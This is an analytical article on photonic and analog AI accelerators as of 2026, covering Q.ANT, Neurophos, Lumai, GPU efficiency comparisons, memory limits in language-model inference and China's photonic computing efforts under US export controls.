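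The material responds almost instantly and takes very little power to hold a setting, so it avoids the power use and stray heat of the heaters in a silicon mesh. However, the effect is weak, so a modulator usually has to be several millimetres long. A chip can therefore hold far fewer modulators than Lightelligence's silicon chips do, and the smaller matrix spreads the overhead of each converter over fewer multiplications.

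Few foundries offered lithium niobate when Q.ANT needed it, so the company set up a pilot production line in Stuttgart with the research institute IMS CHIPS. Owning a line lets Q.ANT change the process without waiting for a foundry with bigger customers. But Q.ANT also has to pay for the equipment and solve every manufacturing problem itself, and a pilot line can't make enough chips for a data-centre product.

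The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich received a first-generation Q.ANT server in 2025. IONOS, a German cloud company, has since started a pilot that gives programmers access to real Q.ANT hardware. Most photonic start-ups have not managed to get their processors to users outside the company. Both installations are meant to test what the processors are good for, and they do not yet show that customers rely on the processors for everyday work.

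In September 2026 Q.ANT also released free software for writing programs in C or Python and trying them on a simulated processor. Its second-generation processor, launched in 2025, performs matrix multiplication and nonlinear functions. Lithium niobate suits nonlinear functions well because a modulator's output follows a curve as the voltage rises, and the chip can use that curve as the function.

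### A Fourier transform in place of attention

On 17 November 2026 Q.ANT presented the NPU Gen 2+, which can also calculate Fourier transforms using light. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the processor and an AMD graphics processor together ran a large language model, with an optical Fourier transform replacing an attention layer.

In attention, the model compares each token with the others and calculates how much each one matters. In "The dogs that chased the cat were tired", it can learn to connect "were" with "dogs" and ignore "cat". These values depend on the words, so the model has to calculate them again for every text. A text of 1,024 tokens has about a million pairs to compare, and doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs.

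A Fourier transform also mixes information from all the tokens, but always in the same proportions, whatever the tokens mean. If four tokens have the values 4, 2, 1 and 3, the first output is their sum, 10, and another is 4 − 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. For the other two outputs, the transform also shifts some values by a quarter of a wave before adding them. The model's later layers then have to identify from these mixtures which words belong together.

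Because the proportions never change, the optics have no weights to load. Light can do the mixing in one pass, as it does behind a lens. On a photonic chip, a flat open region where light from all the inputs spreads out and overlaps can serve as the lens. Q.ANT performs the transform with an on-chip component that it has not described in detail.

Researchers at Google made the same substitution on ordinary chips in 2021, with a model called FNet. Using fixed mixing, FNet reached 92 to 97% of the accuracy of BERT, a similar model with normal attention, and trained about 80% faster on GPUs. Most of the speed gain therefore comes from the change of method and is available on a GPU without optics.

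FNet also had an easier task than a chatbot because it processed finished texts, while a chatbot has to generate each word before the later ones exist. An ordinary Fourier transform mixes every position, including later ones, into every output, so a model that generates text needs a modified version or has to keep some normal attention layers.

The optical part is best compared with the fast Fourier transform, the usual digital method, and not with attention. For 1,024 values, the fast method takes 5,120 multiplications of complex numbers, or about 20,000 ordinary ones. At 0.1 to 1 picojoule each, these multiplications use 2,000 to 20,000 picojoules. An optical transform must convert both parts of every complex number on the way in and again on the way out, which makes 4,096 conversions. At 1 picojoule each, these conversions use about 4,100 picojoules, before counting the laser. By this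 rough estimate, the optical version could use between a fifth and twice as much energy as the digital one.

Q.ANT's announcement contains no measurements of speed, energy or accuracy. The demonstration showed that a Q.ANT processor and a GPU can share the work of running a language model, which is real progress for the software, but it didn't show whether the optical processor made anything faster. Testing that would require three runs of the same task: the original model with attention, the changed model entirely on the GPU, and the changed model with the optical transform. Q.ANT plans to sell systems that combine its Gen 2 and Gen 2+ processors in the second half of 2027.

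### Neurophos and its metasurface modulators

Neurophos, based in Austin, Texas, promises the largest improvement. In January 2026 it raised $110 million in a round led by Gates Frontier that included Microsoft's venture fund M12, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup Neurophos gets $110M to replace electrons with photons* (2026). This brought its total funding to $118 million.

Its modulators are metasurfaces, patterns of structures smaller than the wavelength of light. A voltage changes how much light each modulator reflects. If a beam that represents 4 hits a modulator set to reflect half, the reflected light represents the product, 2. A detector for each output adds up the products by collecting the light from all of that output's modulators. The weights stay in the modulators while new inputs arrive.

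Neurophos says its modulators are one ten-thousandth the size of existing photonic elements. MIT's interferometers took up about 20,000 square micrometres per weight. At a ten-thousandth of that, each modulator would take up 2 square micrometres, and a million would fit on 2 square millimetres. But each modulator needs its own voltage. If the control circuits were on a separate chip, a million connections would take up 100 square millimetres, even at the finest chip-to-chip spacing on Samsung's roadmap, 10 micrometres. To benefit fully from such small modulators, Neurophos has to build them directly on top of the transistors that control them.

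The company has announced more than a million modulators per chip, a speed above 100 GHz, and more than 300 TOPS per watt in early tests. Together, these figures imply a power draw of about 670 watts, which a data centre can supply and cool. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes 2 million operations per multiplication, so at 100 billion multiplications a second the chip would perform 200,000 TOPS, which is then divided by 300 TOPS per watt.

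Each multiplication could then use about 6,700 picojoules. It needs 1,000 input conversions and 1,000 output conversions, so each conversion could use at most 3.3 picojoules, even if nothing else on the chip used any energy. That limit is higher than the 1 to 2 picojoules that Bernstein and colleagues assumed for their optical machine, but Neurophos would need converters that stay within 3.3 picojoules at 100 billion conversions a second. The chip would also need 100 trillion input values per second, or 100 terabytes per second at 8 bits each.

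This calculation doesn't rule the promise out, but the chip can meet it only by keeping its weights for a long time. If setting one weight takes 1 picojoule, the chip has to apply each weight to at least 150 input vectors, or setting the weights will use up the whole energy budget. Long prompts and large batches could provide that much reuse, but writing an answer for a single user could not.

The public figures also lack details needed to interpret the early tests, such as how many modulators worked at once, how precise the results were, and whether the figure of 300 TOPS per watt accounts for the power used by converters and lasers. Morison and colleagues found similar gaps in comparable claims for other photonic chips.

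Neurophos plans a pilot with Terakraft, a Norwegian data-centre operator, in 2027. It hopes to build its first complete systems by early 2028 and start production later that year. This schedule leaves time for only a few rounds of test chips. Michael Stewart, managing partner of M12, considers it realistic, but M12 is an investor in Neurophos. Microsoft is looking into using the chips itself.

### Lumai's free-space processor

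Lumai, an Oxford University spinout, sends light through open space instead of along channels on a chip. It multiplies in much the same way as Microsoft's analog optical computer. Lenses spread each input beam across a line of pixels that hold weights, and other lenses gather the weighted light onto detectors, one for each output.

Large matrices are easier to handle when light travels through open space, because beams can cross without disturbing each other and a lens can copy an input to a thousand places without a thousand splitters. In a laboratory, Wang and colleagues used this approach with 711 × 711 pixels, far more than any photonic chip has handled. A large matrix spreads the converters' energy use over more multiplications, which is the main argument for Lumai's approach. However, the machine is bulkier, and its lenses and pixels have to stay aligned despite vibration from the data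 centre's fans.

In April 2025 Lumai announced more than $10 million in new funding, led by Constructor Capital. Optics and Photonics News' *Lumai Lands Funds to Push 3D Optical Computing* reports the company's claims of 50 times the performance of silicon-only accelerators and a 90% reduction in the cost of running AI models, which were targets for a product in development.

Lumai put the near-term limit of its technology at 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 100,000 TOPS. To reach that rate, a machine with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would need to perform 50 billion matrix-vector multiplications a second. The light sources in Microsoft's similar machine can switch 200 million times a second, 1/250 of the required rate, so Lumai would need much faster modulators for its inputs.

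The pixels that hold the weights don't have to be as fast, but their speed still matters. An ordinary liquid-crystal display takes about a millisecond to change. If Lumai used one, its machine running at top speed could multiply 50 million vectors in the time it took to load the next matrix, so it would need to use each set of weights for 50 million vectors just to spend half its time calculating. Faster pixels would reduce this number. Without them, the machine would suit small, fixed networks much better than the large language models Lumai is aiming at.

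### Arago

Arago, a start-up in Paris, raised $26 million in 2025 for a photonic processor called JEF. The company promises the performance of a GPU for about a tenth of the energy. It has disclosed little about how JEF multiplies, how large its matrix is or how precisely it calculates, so outsiders can't make even the rough check that is possible for Neurophos. A tenfold saving is a more modest target than those of Neurophos and Lumai, but Arago would still have to save energy on memory and converters as well as on multiplication.

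### What was available by December 2026

The entries for Lumai describe its position in April 2025.

| Company | Can be bought or tried | Runs outside the company | Prototype or in-house use | Only announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightelligence | PACE 2 cards and servers, Gazelle kits | PACE 2, mainly at research institutes and universities | LightCube in its own offices; PACE 3's photonic chip | PACE 3 samples by mid-2027 |
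| Q.ANT | Hardware access through the IONOS pilot | First-generation server at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre | Gen 2+ with an AMD GPU | Combined Gen 2 and Gen 2+ systems in late 2027 |
| Neurophos | – | – | Test chips | Pilot in 2027, first complete systems in early 2028 |
| Lumai | – | – | Optical multiplier in development | Accelerator with 50 times the performance of silicon |
| Arago | – | – | – | JEF processor |

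## How optical and analog chips compare with GPUs in 2026

On paper, EnCharge's EN100 laptop card performs nearly seven times as many operations per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a current data-centre GPU, while Lightmatter's photonic processor performs less than a quarter as many. Neither ratio is a good guide to performance in real work. When a language model writes text for a single user, the EN100's advantage falls to about 1.4 times, because speed then depends almost entirely on memory rather than arithmetic.

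### Three chips side by side

The table uses the developers' specifications. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues, 2026) gives the GPU's figures, taken from Nvidia's published data. The EN100's memory bandwidth is the figure Peddie used to estimate the chip's speed.

| | Lightmatter processor | EnCharge EN100 card | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
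| Arithmetic | Photonic | Analog, with capacitors | Digital |
| Peak speed | 65.5 TOPS | More than 200 TOPS | 5,000 TOPS |
| Power | 79.6 W | Up to 8.25 W | 1,400 W |
| TOPS per watt | 0.82 | About 24 | 3.6 |
| Number format | 16-bit block format | Probably 8-bit | 8-bit floating point |
| Analog matrix | Four of 128 × 128 | – | None |
| Memory bandwidth | – | 68 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |

The number formats differ, and a digital processor can usually double its speed by halving the length of its numbers. If Blackwell Ultra runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, it still delivers about 1.8 TOPS per watt, more than twice as much as Lightmatter's processor. But Lightmatter's optics are less precise than the 16-bit format suggests, so the GPU's 8-bit figure may be the fairer comparison. The term "8-bit" is also ambiguous, because Blackwell Ultra is much slower with 8-bit integers than with 8-bit floating-point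 numbers, as Bagchi and colleagues note.

GPU makers also publish "sparse" speeds. If two out of every four weights are zero, Nvidia's chips can skip them, but the company counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the figure. The table uses the dense speed, but not every source does. McMahon's *The physics of optical computing* credits the H100, an older Nvidia GPU, with 4 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit multiplications a second. That matches Nvidia's sparse figure, which includes both skipped operations and additions, so the H100 performs about a quarter as many multiplications on a dense matrix.

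All three speeds are peaks, and the GPU's efficiency figure assumes that it reaches its peak speed at its rated power. In measurements by Bagchi and colleagues, three Nvidia GPUs used 1.5 to 1.9 times as much energy for attention as their rated power and memory speed would suggest.

The power figures also cover different components. The GPU's 1,400 watts and the EN100's 8.25 watts include memory. Lightmatter's 79.6 watts are for the processor, and the company's servers hold up to eight of these with two ordinary host processors. If each host used 300 watts, that would add 75 watts per photonic processor in a full server and cut its efficiency to about 0.42 TOPS per watt. GPUs need hosts too, but an extra 75 watts would raise Blackwell Ultra's power by only about 5%.

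The EN100 is also a laptop product. Any chip can save energy by running slowly at a low voltage, so part of the EN100's efficiency lead over a data-centre GPU may not come from analog arithmetic. A digital laptop chip with the same memory would be a better comparison.

### How papers arrive at their efficiency figures

Efficiency figures in research papers differ even more in what they include. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that published photonic efficiencies span several orders of magnitude, even for similar designs. It attributes this mainly to differences in tasks, precision and assumed utilization, and to inconsistent accounting for lasers, converters and calibration.

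*Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics* (2026) also surveys the unusual ways some developers count operations. One team multiplied the number of modulating elements by the frame rate, then by 256 because the data had eight bits. Another counted every pixel of a light modulator as connected to every pixel of the detector. With a million pixels on each side, one flash of light would count as a trillion multiplications, although the user can set only a million values. Using fast Fourier transforms, a digital computer would need something like a hundred million operations to calculate how the light spreads.

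The choice of digital baseline can reverse the result. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) describes a chip that classifies an image in 843 nanoseconds at 10.83 watts, using 9.1 microjoules. Each image takes 249,480 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), so each MAC uses 36.5 pJ. The paper calls this 220 to 330 times less than Nvidia's GPUs use. Yet Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra uses 0.56 pJ per MAC at its rated peak, about 65 times less than the photonic chip.

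The paper's claim implies that the GPU uses 8,000 to 12,000 pJ per MAC, which is believable only if the GPU is almost idle, for example because it is running a tiny network on one image at a time. The photonic chip might save energy on such a task, but a small digital chip would save more. The 10.83-watt figure also excludes the converters and the laser, which would raise the power to about 14.1 watts.

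### The University of Florida's 1,000-fold gain

The University of Florida's *America's next AI accelerator constraint* reports nearly 1,000 times the energy efficiency of an all-electronic baseline and 6.5 times faster training. It presents the work as an alternative to adding more GPUs, but the experiment only sorted laser beams whose wavefronts twist in different ways (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Orbital angular momentum beams demultiplexing using hybrid Fourier phase shift neural network*). Such beams could carry separate streams of data through the air.

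The team's machine took the Fourier transform of the incoming beam and changed its phase with a light modulator, while electronics ran the rest of the network. The team compared it with an electronic network they had designed themselves, which had a single convolution layer. Such a layer slides a small pattern of weights across an image.

A gain of this size is plausible for this step. The input is already light, so the optical part doesn't need a converter to receive it, and a lens performs the Fourier transform without using power. A language model would not benefit in the same way, because its inputs are numbers in digital memory. The modulator changes only 60 times a second. The university hopes to have a prototype in 2027 that combines much faster photonic parts with electronics.

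Another Florida group's chip performs convolutions with microscopic lenses. The University of Florida's *New light-based chip boosts power efficiency of AI tasks 100 fold* describes its key computation as using "near zero energy". In *Near-energy-free Photonic Fourier Transformation for Convolution Operation Acceleration*, Yang, Peserico and colleagues (2025) report that the chip classified handwritten digits with 98.0% accuracy. They project an efficiency of 305 TOPS per watt, about 85 times Blackwell Ultra's, for a version that uses several wavelengths at once.

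Even if a step really becomes 100 or 1,000 times more efficient, the total saving depends on what share of the system's energy the step used before. If that share was f and the step becomes g times more efficient, the whole system becomes 1/(1 − f + f/g) times more efficient.

| Share of energy used by the step | Total gain if the step improves 100-fold | Total gain if it improves 1,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
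| 20% | 1.25-fold | 1.25-fold |
| 50% | 1.98-fold | 2.00-fold |
| 90% | 9.2-fold | 9.9-fold |
| 99% | 50-fold | 91-fold |

Making multiplication 1,000 times more energy-efficient rather than 100 times matters only when multiplication uses nearly all the energy. *Sangam* (2025), which models a digital accelerator that computes next to its memory, suggests that multiplication uses far less than that in language models. For a model with 7 billion weights, computation and communication together took about 5 to 20% of the energy, and reading memory took the rest. Eliminating the energy used for multiplication would therefore save at most about a fifth of the total.

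### Why generating text is hard for these chips

When a language model serves a single user, it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per token. With 8-bit weights, that is two operations per byte read. Blackwell Ultra can perform 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it can use only about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. For a model with 70 billion weights, reading the weights takes 8.75 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds. Even an infinitely fast optical multiplier would not shorten the 8.75 milliseconds spent reading weights.

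The EN100 is even less balanced, as it can perform about 2,900 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. For this task, memory bandwidth per watt is a better measure than TOPS per watt. The EN100 provides 8.2 gigabytes a second per watt and the GPU 5.7, which gives the 1.4-fold advantage. Both chips would probably draw less than their maximum power while their arithmetic units are idle, so the true ratio could be somewhat different. Any remaining lead comes mostly from the EN100's memory, which a digital chip could use just as well.

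With small and medium batches, weights make up 90 to 99% of a model's memory traffic, according to *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026). If Blackwell Ultra served about 310 users at once, it would use each weight enough times per read to keep its arithmetic units busy. But the GPU also has to read data for each user's conversation, and in long conversations this can cause more memory traffic than the weights.

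Analog in-memory computing avoids fetching weights from a distance, but some digital chips already do this too, so it has to compete with them as well as with ordinary GPUs. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) argues that a watt used for memory bandwidth yields more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic. It cites Groq, whose design keeps a model's working data in fast memory on the processors and spreads large models across many chips.

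Attention is particularly hard for photonic chips because both of the matrices it multiplies change with every input text. Zhu and colleagues estimate that an ordinary processor takes about 1.5 milliseconds to calculate an interferometer mesh's settings for a new 12 × 12 matrix. In that time, the mesh could have multiplied 7.5 million vectors at its rate of 5 billion a second. Microring banks encode numbers as brightness, which cannot be negative, so multiplying two numbers that can both be negative takes two to four times the hardware or energy.

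Bagchi and colleagues found a way to use optics in attention, but their result also shows that a huge gain in arithmetic can achieve little. A model normally stores two lists of numbers, the key and the value, for each earlier token. It could read half as much from memory if it stored only the single list from which it calculated them. On a Blackwell Ultra GPU, though, recalculating the key and value would take 121 nanoseconds per token, 79 times as long as reading the single list.

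The proposed machine does the recalculation with light. Each optical unit holds 2,048 × 2,048 weights on tiny mirrors and accepts 8 billion vectors a second. Six units working in parallel perform about 80 times as many operations a second as Blackwell Ultra, just enough to keep up with the memory. In simulation, attention runs almost twice as fast, but a complete layer of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, runs only 1.18 times as fast with one user and 32,000 tokens of text.

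The gain is small because most of the data the GPU reads is weights, which the optical machine does not reduce. For each new token, the GPU reads about 1.8 gigabytes of weights and 0.8 gigabytes of stored keys and values per layer. The optical machine halves only the keys and values, which reduces the total from 2.6 gigabytes to 2.2. With many users, the keys and values would take up more data than the weights, and the speed-up would get closer to twofold. However, many newer models share keys and values within the attention step, which leaves less data for the optical machine to reduce.

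The machine's estimated energy use for attention is 23% below that of a Blackwell Ultra at its rated power, and 37 to 43% below what the team measured on older GPUs. Converters and receiver amplifiers use 67% of that energy, and the laser uses 2.7%. Nobody has built the machine, and its 2,048 × 2,048 mirror array is a design target. Two of the six authors work for Lumai, which is developing this kind of hardware.

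*LightCode* simulated GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and also found that moving work to photonic hardware saved a lot of energy but did not make the models any faster. Reading a long prompt suits optics better, and Lumai's newer machine, Iris Nova, is meant for that stage, according to Bagchi and colleagues.

### Does the advantage grow with size?

The optimistic case is that optical computers will outperform electronic ones once their matrices are large enough to make up for the time and energy their converters use. McMahon thinks a matrix probably has to be more than 10,000 units wide before optics beats electronics in speed or energy.

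Larger matrices also use light more efficiently. Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages 10,000 is typically off by about 100, or 1%. This error depends on the total number of photons, not on how many products they represent. To reach 1% precision, a sum of 100 products therefore needs 100 photons per product, while a sum of 10,000 products needs only one per product.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, tested whether language models can benefit from this. They ran a sample of a small model's calculations on a laboratory machine with a display and a light modulator, measured the errors, and simulated complete models with similar errors. The simulated models worked nearly as well as digital ones. In further simulations with only photon noise, the light needed per multiplication was almost inversely proportional to the model's width.

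The team then estimated the energy use of much larger machines. It projected that they would use about 140 times less energy than Nvidia's A100 for a model with 530 billion weights, and 8,500 times less for a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion weights. McMahon co-wrote this paper, so it is not independent support for his view.

Papers still cite the projection as evidence. *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* (2026) states that the energy advantage of optical processors grows with model size, using data adapted from *Optical Transformers*. But the models in the simulations were at most 1,536 units wide, and the estimates assume hardware that doesn't exist:

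| Machine | Weights in one matrix | Vectors per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed in *Optical Transformers* | 100 million | 10 billion |
| McMahon's near-term target | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Bagchi and colleagues' design | 4.2 million | 8 billion |
| Lightelligence's PACE 2 | 16,384 | Up to 1 billion |
| Lightmatter's processor, each core | 16,384 | 500 million |

McMahon's target is about as fast as PACE 2, so the main obstacle is size. The target matrix has 100 million weights, which makes it about 6,000 times larger than the one in either of the last two machines. McMahon thinks the most likely way to reach that size soon is to send light through lenses and open space. He considers this a major engineering task, but one that is possible in principle with existing types of components.

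The projection also assumes that the machine loads its weights once and reuses them forever. Anderson and colleagues estimate that holding each weight takes 5.6 microwatts, or about 3 megawatts for 530 billion weights. If a new vector arrives every 0.1 nanoseconds, this power is spread over 10 billion tokens a second and adds very little energy per token. Below about 10 million tokens a second, holding the weights alone would take more energy per token than the arithmetic on Blackwell Ultra at its peak. Cells that hold their weights without power would solve this problem, but one machine would need 530 billion working cells.

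The assumption about digital chips has held up better. Anderson and colleagues assumed the A100 uses 0.3 pJ per MAC, which is less than the 0.56 pJ Blackwell Ultra uses with 8-bit numbers even at its rated peak. They were therefore not comparing optics with an unusually inefficient GPU.

Language models now process longer texts, which makes them less suited to optical hardware. The simulated models handled 1,024 tokens at a time, whereas Bagchi and colleagues tested their design with up to a million. Attention takes up a larger share of the work as texts get longer, and *Optical Transformers* found it inefficient on optical hardware because it involves a lot of data and relatively little computation.

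Zhu and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for photonic computing, and their result doesn't depend on huge matrices. They simulated complete systems, including memory, lasers and converters, with eight 8 × 8 photonic cores, 12 wavelengths, 8-bit precision and a 5 GHz clock. In these simulations, a crossbar with fast modulators for both inputs and weights was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200. Converters and data movement limited the efficiency of the interferometer meshes and microring banks.

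That result needs to be confirmed on a working chip, because it compares a simulated design with GPU specifications, and Zhu had helped to develop the winning design. Morison and colleagues modelled a different multi-wavelength chip and found an efficiency of only 1.4 TOPS per watt at 4 bits of precision, less than half of Blackwell Ultra's figure at 8 bits. In Zhu and colleagues' own simulations, efficiency drops steeply as precision increases.

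For the model with 530 billion weights, *Optical Transformers* implies about 0.002 pJ per MAC, but Lightmatter's processor uses 2.4 pJ, more than 1,000 times as much. Skalli and Brunner likewise found that reported efficiencies were several orders of magnitude below the extrapolated ones. The scaling argument is physically sound, but so far it has been of little use in predicting how machines that anyone can build will perform. McMahon himself advises against competing with digital processors at the tasks they already do well. He expects optics to outperform them first where the input is already light, as in a camera or a communication link. The Florida beam sorter performs a task of this kind.

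### No results on a shared benchmark

MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, is the best-known test for comparing AI hardware. Participants run the same models under common rules and publish the results. The April 2026 inference round had 24 participating organizations and included five newly available processors (Kanter, 2026, *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*). The accelerators came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel (taekim, *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*). No optical or analog company appears to have announced a result in that round or any other. IBM's 2023 analog speech chip ran an MLPerf network for a research paper, not as an official entry.

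The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* points out that even these results from a shared test are only partly comparable, because the three companies used different systems, models and scenarios. The results still show how much speed depends on the conditions. NVIDIA reports about 2.5 million tokens a second for the language model DeepSeek-R1 when response time doesn't matter, and about 250,000 when users need quick answers. Some of this tenfold difference may come from system size, since the results come from several entries.

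MLPerf's accuracy rules could be hard for optical and analog chips to meet. They usually require at least 99% of the accuracy of a high-precision reference, while Lightmatter's processor reached 97.8% on its small-photograph test without retraining. Companies can enter a separate division that lets them change the model, but their results are then harder to compare with a GPU's.

For an optical or analog chip, a useful entry would have to report more than tokens per second:

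- the electricity drawn at the wall, including lasers, cooling, memory and host processors
- the accuracy, number of users and response time in the same run
- the share of the multiplications that the optical or analog part performed
- the time and energy spent on loading weights and recalibrating, over a run of several hours
- the result of the same run with a digital circuit in place of the optical or analog part

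The last item matters most for cards like PACE 2, whose electronic chip can perform as many operations as its optics. It is also the easiest to provide, because the company already has the software and digital hardware.

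## Export controls and China's interest in photonic computing

The United States restricts exports to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Photonic chips don't need the finest manufacturing processes, so some people see them as a way around these restrictions. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) takes this view of a laboratory that Lightelligence and Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened in June 2026. The argument works for the photonic chip itself, but a complete processor also needs electronic chips and fast memory, which the restrictions can still affect.

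### The Shanghai laboratory

The Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems is a city laboratory, not a national one. Shanghai's science commission (上海市科学技术委员会) approved it along with nine others in *关于上海市2025年度高水平机构建设运行计划“重点实验室”筹建立项的通知* (2025). Zou Weiwen, a photonics professor at Jiao Tong, directs the laboratory, and Lightelligence's founder, Yichen Shen, advises it. A city programme for silicon photonics supports it, according to 电子产品世界's *曦智共建* (2026), but its budget doesn't appear to be public.

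上观新闻's *上海启动全国首个光计算重点实验室，打造国际一流平台，攻坚AI算力瓶颈* (2026) gives three targets for 2035: an "integration scale" of more than 100,000, a complete set of optical computing software, and an application market worth more than RMB 20 billion. The first target is modest if it refers to the number of components on a chip. PACE 2 already has more than 40,000 components, or about 2.4 per matrix entry. At the same ratio, PACE 3, whose photonic chip came back from the factory in 2026, would have about 160,000. The market target is close to Frost & Sullivan's forecast in Lightelligence's listing document, which implies about RMB 21 billion in 2035 if growth is steady from 2031 to 2036.

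Public funding started earlier. In its 2022 call, a national photonics programme planned to spend RMB 359 million on 27 topics, which covered communications and displays as well as optical computing and storage, according to 国家重点研发计划's *信息光子技术”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南* (2022). Two more city laboratories opened in September 2026. The Shanghai laboratory works on brain-inspired optical computing for factories, transport and communications, according to 科学网's *上海启动神经形态光计算与边缘智能重点实验室* (2026). The Beijing laboratory covers optical links and optical computing, according to 东方财富网's *高速光互联与计算技术北京市重点实验室落地北京经开区* (2026).

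### Chips from Chinese universities

The best-known Chinese photonic chip is probably Taichi, which a Tsinghua University team described in Science in April 2024. The team reported an efficiency of 160 TOPS per watt and 91.89% accuracy in sorting handwritten characters into 1,623 categories. In parts of the chip, light spreads through a fixed pattern of tiny structures that mixes many inputs at once. Interferometers provide the adjustable weights. To limit accumulated errors, the team divided each task among shallow units working in parallel. A few units can handle many categories this way, since eleven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2,048 of them.

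Taichi's efficiency figure is about 44 times that of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. But the factory fixes the patterns that do much of the mixing, so users can't load a language model's weights into them.

Tsinghua's earlier ACCEL chip, described in Nature in 2023, processes images that arrive as light. Its developers reported 4,600 TOPS, with optics performing more than 99% of the operations, even though its electronics were made on an old 180-nanometre process. In one test, ACCEL sorted photographs into three categories with 82% accuracy. In 2024 Tsinghua researchers presented Taichi-II, a way of training optical networks with light. Training normally sends errors backwards through a digital model of the network. Taichi-II instead sends light forwards through the real optics a second time, so it doesn't need an exact model of their defects.

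*Hardware-aware lightweight photonic spiking neural network for pattern classification* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine built from an interferometer mesh and an array of 16 lasers. The lasers supply the nonlinear step by emitting a pulse when their input is strong enough. A real network has far more inputs than the chips have ports, so software first reduces each image to a few numbers that describe its coarse patterns. The system classified 90% of handwritten digits correctly, and the mesh achieved 1.39 TOPS per watt, less than half of Blackwell Ultra's figure.

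These chips show that Chinese groups can design and test advanced photonic hardware. But none of the chips has done the work that Chinese companies want restricted GPUs for, such as training or serving a large language model.

### Does photonics get around the restrictions?

Zou told 上观新闻 that a photonic chip made on a 40-nanometre process can match the performance of a conventional chip made below 7 nanometres. According to 华尔街见闻's *对话曦智科技* (2026), Lightelligence's photonic chips mostly use processes of 45 nanometres or above, and the company works with leading Chinese foundries. Its finance chief, Zhang Hong, says companies from all countries compete on the same terms in optical computing because nobody needs the most advanced processes.

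Whether Zou is right depends on whether by performance he means energy efficiency or speed. Nvidia rates its 7-nanometre A100 at 624 TOPS with 8-bit integers and 400 watts, or about 1.6 TOPS per watt. Lightelligence's PACE achieves 2.38 TOPS per watt, although the A100's 400 watts include its memory. But the A100 is far faster. The optical part of PACE 2 peaks at 32 TOPS, with less precise inputs, so it would take about 20 of these cards to match one A100.

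The photonic chip also needs an electronic chip to control it and convert its signals. Chinese foundries can readily use the 28-nanometre process that produced PACE's control chip. A finer process could make the electronics faster and more efficient, but US rules make it harder for a Chinese company to order such a chip abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or finer is a restricted data-centre chip. One way for the foundry to overcome this presumption is to package the chip outside China and confirm that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A small control chip would easily meet that limit. But Lightelligence, which considers the joint packaging of photonic and electronic chips one of its special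 skills, would have to leave this step to the foundry or an approved packaging company.

Memory is a bigger problem. The same rules require a licence to export high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used with AI processors, to China. At the laboratory's launch, Shen said that storage, data throughput and links between components can limit real AI systems more than computing does, 电子产品世界 reported. A photonic multiplier would therefore replace the part that often limits the system less, but the system would still need restricted memory or a Chinese substitute.

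Design software is another possible weak point. In May 2025 the US government began requiring the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Cadence and Synopsys, to get licences for sales to China. It lifted the requirement in July but could reimpose it. Photonic designers use tools from some of the same suppliers.

Even the people promoting optical computing in China don't expect it to replace GPUs soon. Experts at a meeting on the day of the launch recommended looking for niches where it offers three to five times better value for money. They thought an application that won 1% of the computing market would be enough to get the industry started. 智东西's *光计算来到商业化拐点，中国企业开始创造自己的“硬件彩票”* (2026) also points out that customers have little reason to rewrite their software for unproven hardware, while suppliers can't cut costs without orders.

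Optical links offer China a more immediate benefit, because they can join many weaker chips into one large system. *WAIC大咖说* (黄, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lightelligence, the server maker ZTE and the GPU designer Biren delivered a cluster of several thousand GPUs with optical links and switches. The cluster ran language models faster than less tightly connected clusters, though not as well as Google's mature systems. Peking University has also developed an optical system for linking standard electronic chips, which still do the computing. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) reports a 100-fold increase in speed, but the system relies on specific algorithms as well as the optical links.

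Shen says he wants to keep China from falling as far behind the US in silicon photonics as it has in electronic chips. This is more realistic than getting around the present restrictions, and it explains why Lightelligence keeps spending on optical computing while most of its income comes from links.

### How US rules measure a chip

The main US control on AI chips, an entry called 3A090, uses a score called total processing performance:

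total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and doubling it usually gives the TOPS figure on a datasheet. A score of 4,800 or more puts a data-centre chip in the most restricted category. Chips that score at least 1,600 can also need a licence if their performance per square millimetre is high enough.

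Lightmatter's 2025 processor performs 65.5 TOPS in a 16-bit format, so it scores 65.5 × 16 = 1,048. That is less than a quarter of 4,800 and below 1,600. The real score might be lower, because the analog signals have less than 16 bits of precision.

| Chip | Peak TOPS | Bits | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythic M1 | 25 | 8 | 200 |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| EnCharge EN100 | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
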